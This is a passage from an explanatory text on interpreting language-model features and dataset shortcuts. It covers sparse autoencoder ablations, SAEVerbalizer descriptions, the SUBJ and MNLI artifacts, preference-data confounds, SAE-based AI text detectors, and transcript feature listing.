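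To check that the lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features one at a time, each on the text that activated it most. They measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed and compared this with the effect of switching off a non-semantic feature of similar size. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. If the other scores stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200.

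Other features affect *attention*, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens when processing a later one. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer to find features that should strongly affect which earlier tokens a token draws on, or how much later tokens draw on it. Switching off a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a comparison feature. For the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. A description of such a feature based on example texts could be accurate and still omit its main effect.

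These experiments are also limited because they test each feature on its most activating text, where its effect is probably unusually large, and examine attention only in the next layer. A feature that fails the semantic test may still be meaningful, since it could represent an idea that no small set of tokens expresses.

### Descriptions from a direction alone

A list of tokens or attention effects still needs an interpreter. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to write a description from the decoder direction alone. They add the direction to the model's internal activity $h$ while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

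$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the typical size of the activity at that point, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The model then writes a phrase such as "river names and descriptions". It is trained on up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia.

The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52% of 1,000 new features, compared with less than 2% without the training. The trained version also reached 64% on a second autoencoder, which was attached to the same layer of the same model but not used in training. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, the model could combine their meanings. For example, it described "River names and descriptions" and "overflowing" as "river overflow".

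Some disagreements may be improvements. Meng and colleagues give these examples:

| From example texts | From the direction | What activates the feature most |
|---|---|---|
| "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "forever" | The word "forever" in varied contexts |
| "Gu followed by letters or syllables" | "gu- prefix" | Unrelated words such as "guarana" and "gucci" |
| "energetic social activities and atmospheres" | "lively atmosphere" | The word "lively", including in debates and music |

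In the first row, the proposer apparently generalised from a single word to its meaning. Testing near misses such as "permanent" and "eternal" could settle the matter, since the narrower description is right if the feature doesn't activate on them. In the last row, even "lively atmosphere" seems too broad or too narrow, because a lively debate isn't an atmosphere and the feature may simply respond to the word "lively".

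Meng and colleagues selected these cases by hand, and they stress that agreement with a reference doesn't establish that a description is correct. Their method also depends on example texts more than it first appears. The model receives the direction a feature adds to the network, but it learned to answer with descriptions of what activates features. It can reproduce the mistakes in those descriptions, and its training doesn't reward it for naming a feature's effect.

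### Shortcuts in datasets

With a labelled dataset, the groups already exist, and the aim is to find out what the labels separate. Label names can mislead. The SUBJ dataset labels text as subjective or objective, but it actually separates film reviews from plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues list four papers, one from their own group, that had used it to test whether models can recognise subjective text with few or no examples. Such a test can penalise a model for correctly recognising subjective text, because a plot summary that calls its villain heartless counts as objective and a review that states a film's length counts as subjective.

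Their next case is MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can reason from a premise to a second sentence, which may follow from the premise or contradict it. Zhong and colleagues gave their system only the second sentences and used it to describe how the contradictions differed. It produced the descriptions "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb".

Leaving out the premises makes this finding easy to interpret. No sentence is a contradiction by itself, so any pattern that separates the classes without the premise must be a side effect of how people built the dataset. Earlier researchers had already found this shortcut, so the case was a test with a known answer. They had also shown that some models predict a contradiction whenever a sentence contains words like "not" or "never". Such a model would wrongly call "nobody is awake" a contradiction of "everyone is asleep".

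The same procedure can compare two datasets for one task, which helps explain why a model does well on one and badly on the other. When Zhong and colleagues compared MNLI with SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, the system produced the description "describes a picture" for SNLI's sentences. For a dataset designed to test reasoning about numbers, it produced the description that the sentences had more number words. Both descriptions match what is known about how the datasets were made.

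A shortcut in a dataset is only a risk until somebody shows that a model uses it. The spam experiment described earlier is therefore better evidence about the classifier than the description that led to it. That description, "has a higher number of hyperlinks", is about the messages and would be just as true if the classifier ignored links. The classifier's 99% accuracy on other messages from the dataset doesn't show whether it uses links, because links separate the classes there too. Even comparing the messages it blocks with those it lets through couldn't isolate the effect of links, because spam with links may also mention prizes and phone numbers.

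Removing only the links from ten messages changed the classifier's decision from spam to not spam every time. If the ten were a random sample of such messages, the same would happen for at least 74% of them, with 95% confidence. Removing a link also shortens the message, which could explain the change. Replacing each link with ordinary words of the same length would test that explanation.

### Comparing the behaviour of models

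Data from chatbot comparisons can be split into two groups in several ways, and it is easy to choose one split and interpret it as another. Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts, and people pick the better answer each time. Comparing A's answers with B's shows how the models' writing differs. Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones shows which features are associated with people's choices. Comparing the prompts that A wins with those that B wins shows which kinds of prompts A handles better.

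A difference between two models can also show up as a difference between preferred and rejected answers. Suppose 70% of model A's answers contain a list but only 30% of model B's do, and people prefer A's answer 60% of the time because it is more accurate, regardless of lists. Lists then appear in $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$ of preferred answers and 46% of rejected ones. "Contains a list" separates the groups by 8 percentage points only because the better model uses lists more often. Comparing two answers from the same model removes this difference between models. Adding a list to an answer without changing its content, and asking people again, would test the effect of lists directly.

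In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a broader split, between texts written by people and texts written by language models. They trained Gemma-2-2B to tell the two apart, using 610,000 documents and text from dozens of models. They then described the features of sparse autoencoders attached to the model, and built a linear classifier from the features whose descriptions passed a test.

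A language model described each feature from ten short extracts, grouped by how strongly the feature responded to them and including some to which it did not respond. To test the description, the same model used it to predict the activity group of 50 documents. Dugan and colleagues kept a feature only if the predicted and true groups had a rank correlation of at least 0.7. For an unrelated description, the standard deviation of this correlation is about 0.14, so hardly any would pass by chance. A description with a true correlation of 0.65, just below the threshold, could often pass by chance.

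They also did this with the ordinary Gemma-2-2B, which had no training in detection, after adapting its autoencoders to the same documents. The table shows how often each classifier gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human one:

| Classifier | Familiar sources | New test set 1 | New test set 2 | New test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
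| Described features of the detector | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Described features of the ordinary model | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Grammar, punctuation and similar features | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

The detector's own features nearly reproduce its results, including its poor performance on the second new test set. The ordinary model's features do better on all three new sets. Explaining why this detector flagged a student's essay still requires the detector's features, since another model's features could give a reason that the detector never used. Features that still work on new sources are better for learning how AI writing differs from human writing.

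The linear classifier also avoids part of the problem with triggers and effects. Each feature's contribution to its decision is the feature's activity times its weight, so an auditor can see exactly how much each feature mattered. This applies only to the new classifier, because the original detector may reach the same answers in another way, even if the two are similarly accurate. The feature descriptions are also approximate, and the classifier uses a feature's activity even where it doesn't match the description.

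Text length also needs checking, because a difference in length between human and AI texts could look like a difference in style. Dugan and colleagues record a feature's strongest response anywhere in a document. If a feature responds to 5% of passages, it will respond somewhere in 23% of documents with five passages and 40% of documents with ten.

### Listing the features of transcripts

Researchers who can't see inside a model can build a set of features from its transcripts. A language model reads each user message, each stretch of the model's reasoning and each response separately, and lists what is notable about it, such as "backtracks in reasoning" or "adopts a persona". A program embeds these phrases and groups similar ones, and a language model names each group. Each group becomes a 0/1 feature, which researchers can use to compare transcripts that show some behaviour with those that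 don't.

Compared with a sparse autoencoder, this approach gives features that cover a whole message instead of a single token, and it's usually clearer why a feature applies. It also works for models available only through a chat window. But a language model has to read every new transcript, which takes more compute than running an autoencoder, and it lists a few dozen features where an autoencoder may record thousands. It can also miss properties that don't stand out.

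The features have no direct connection to the model's internal activity, so a researcher can't switch one off and has to test its effect by editing the prompt. If a model gives up more often in transcripts where the user sounds impatient, the researcher can rewrite the impatient messages politely, keep the task the same, and run each version many times. The model will give up just as often after the rewrite if the real cause is that impatient users bring harder problems.
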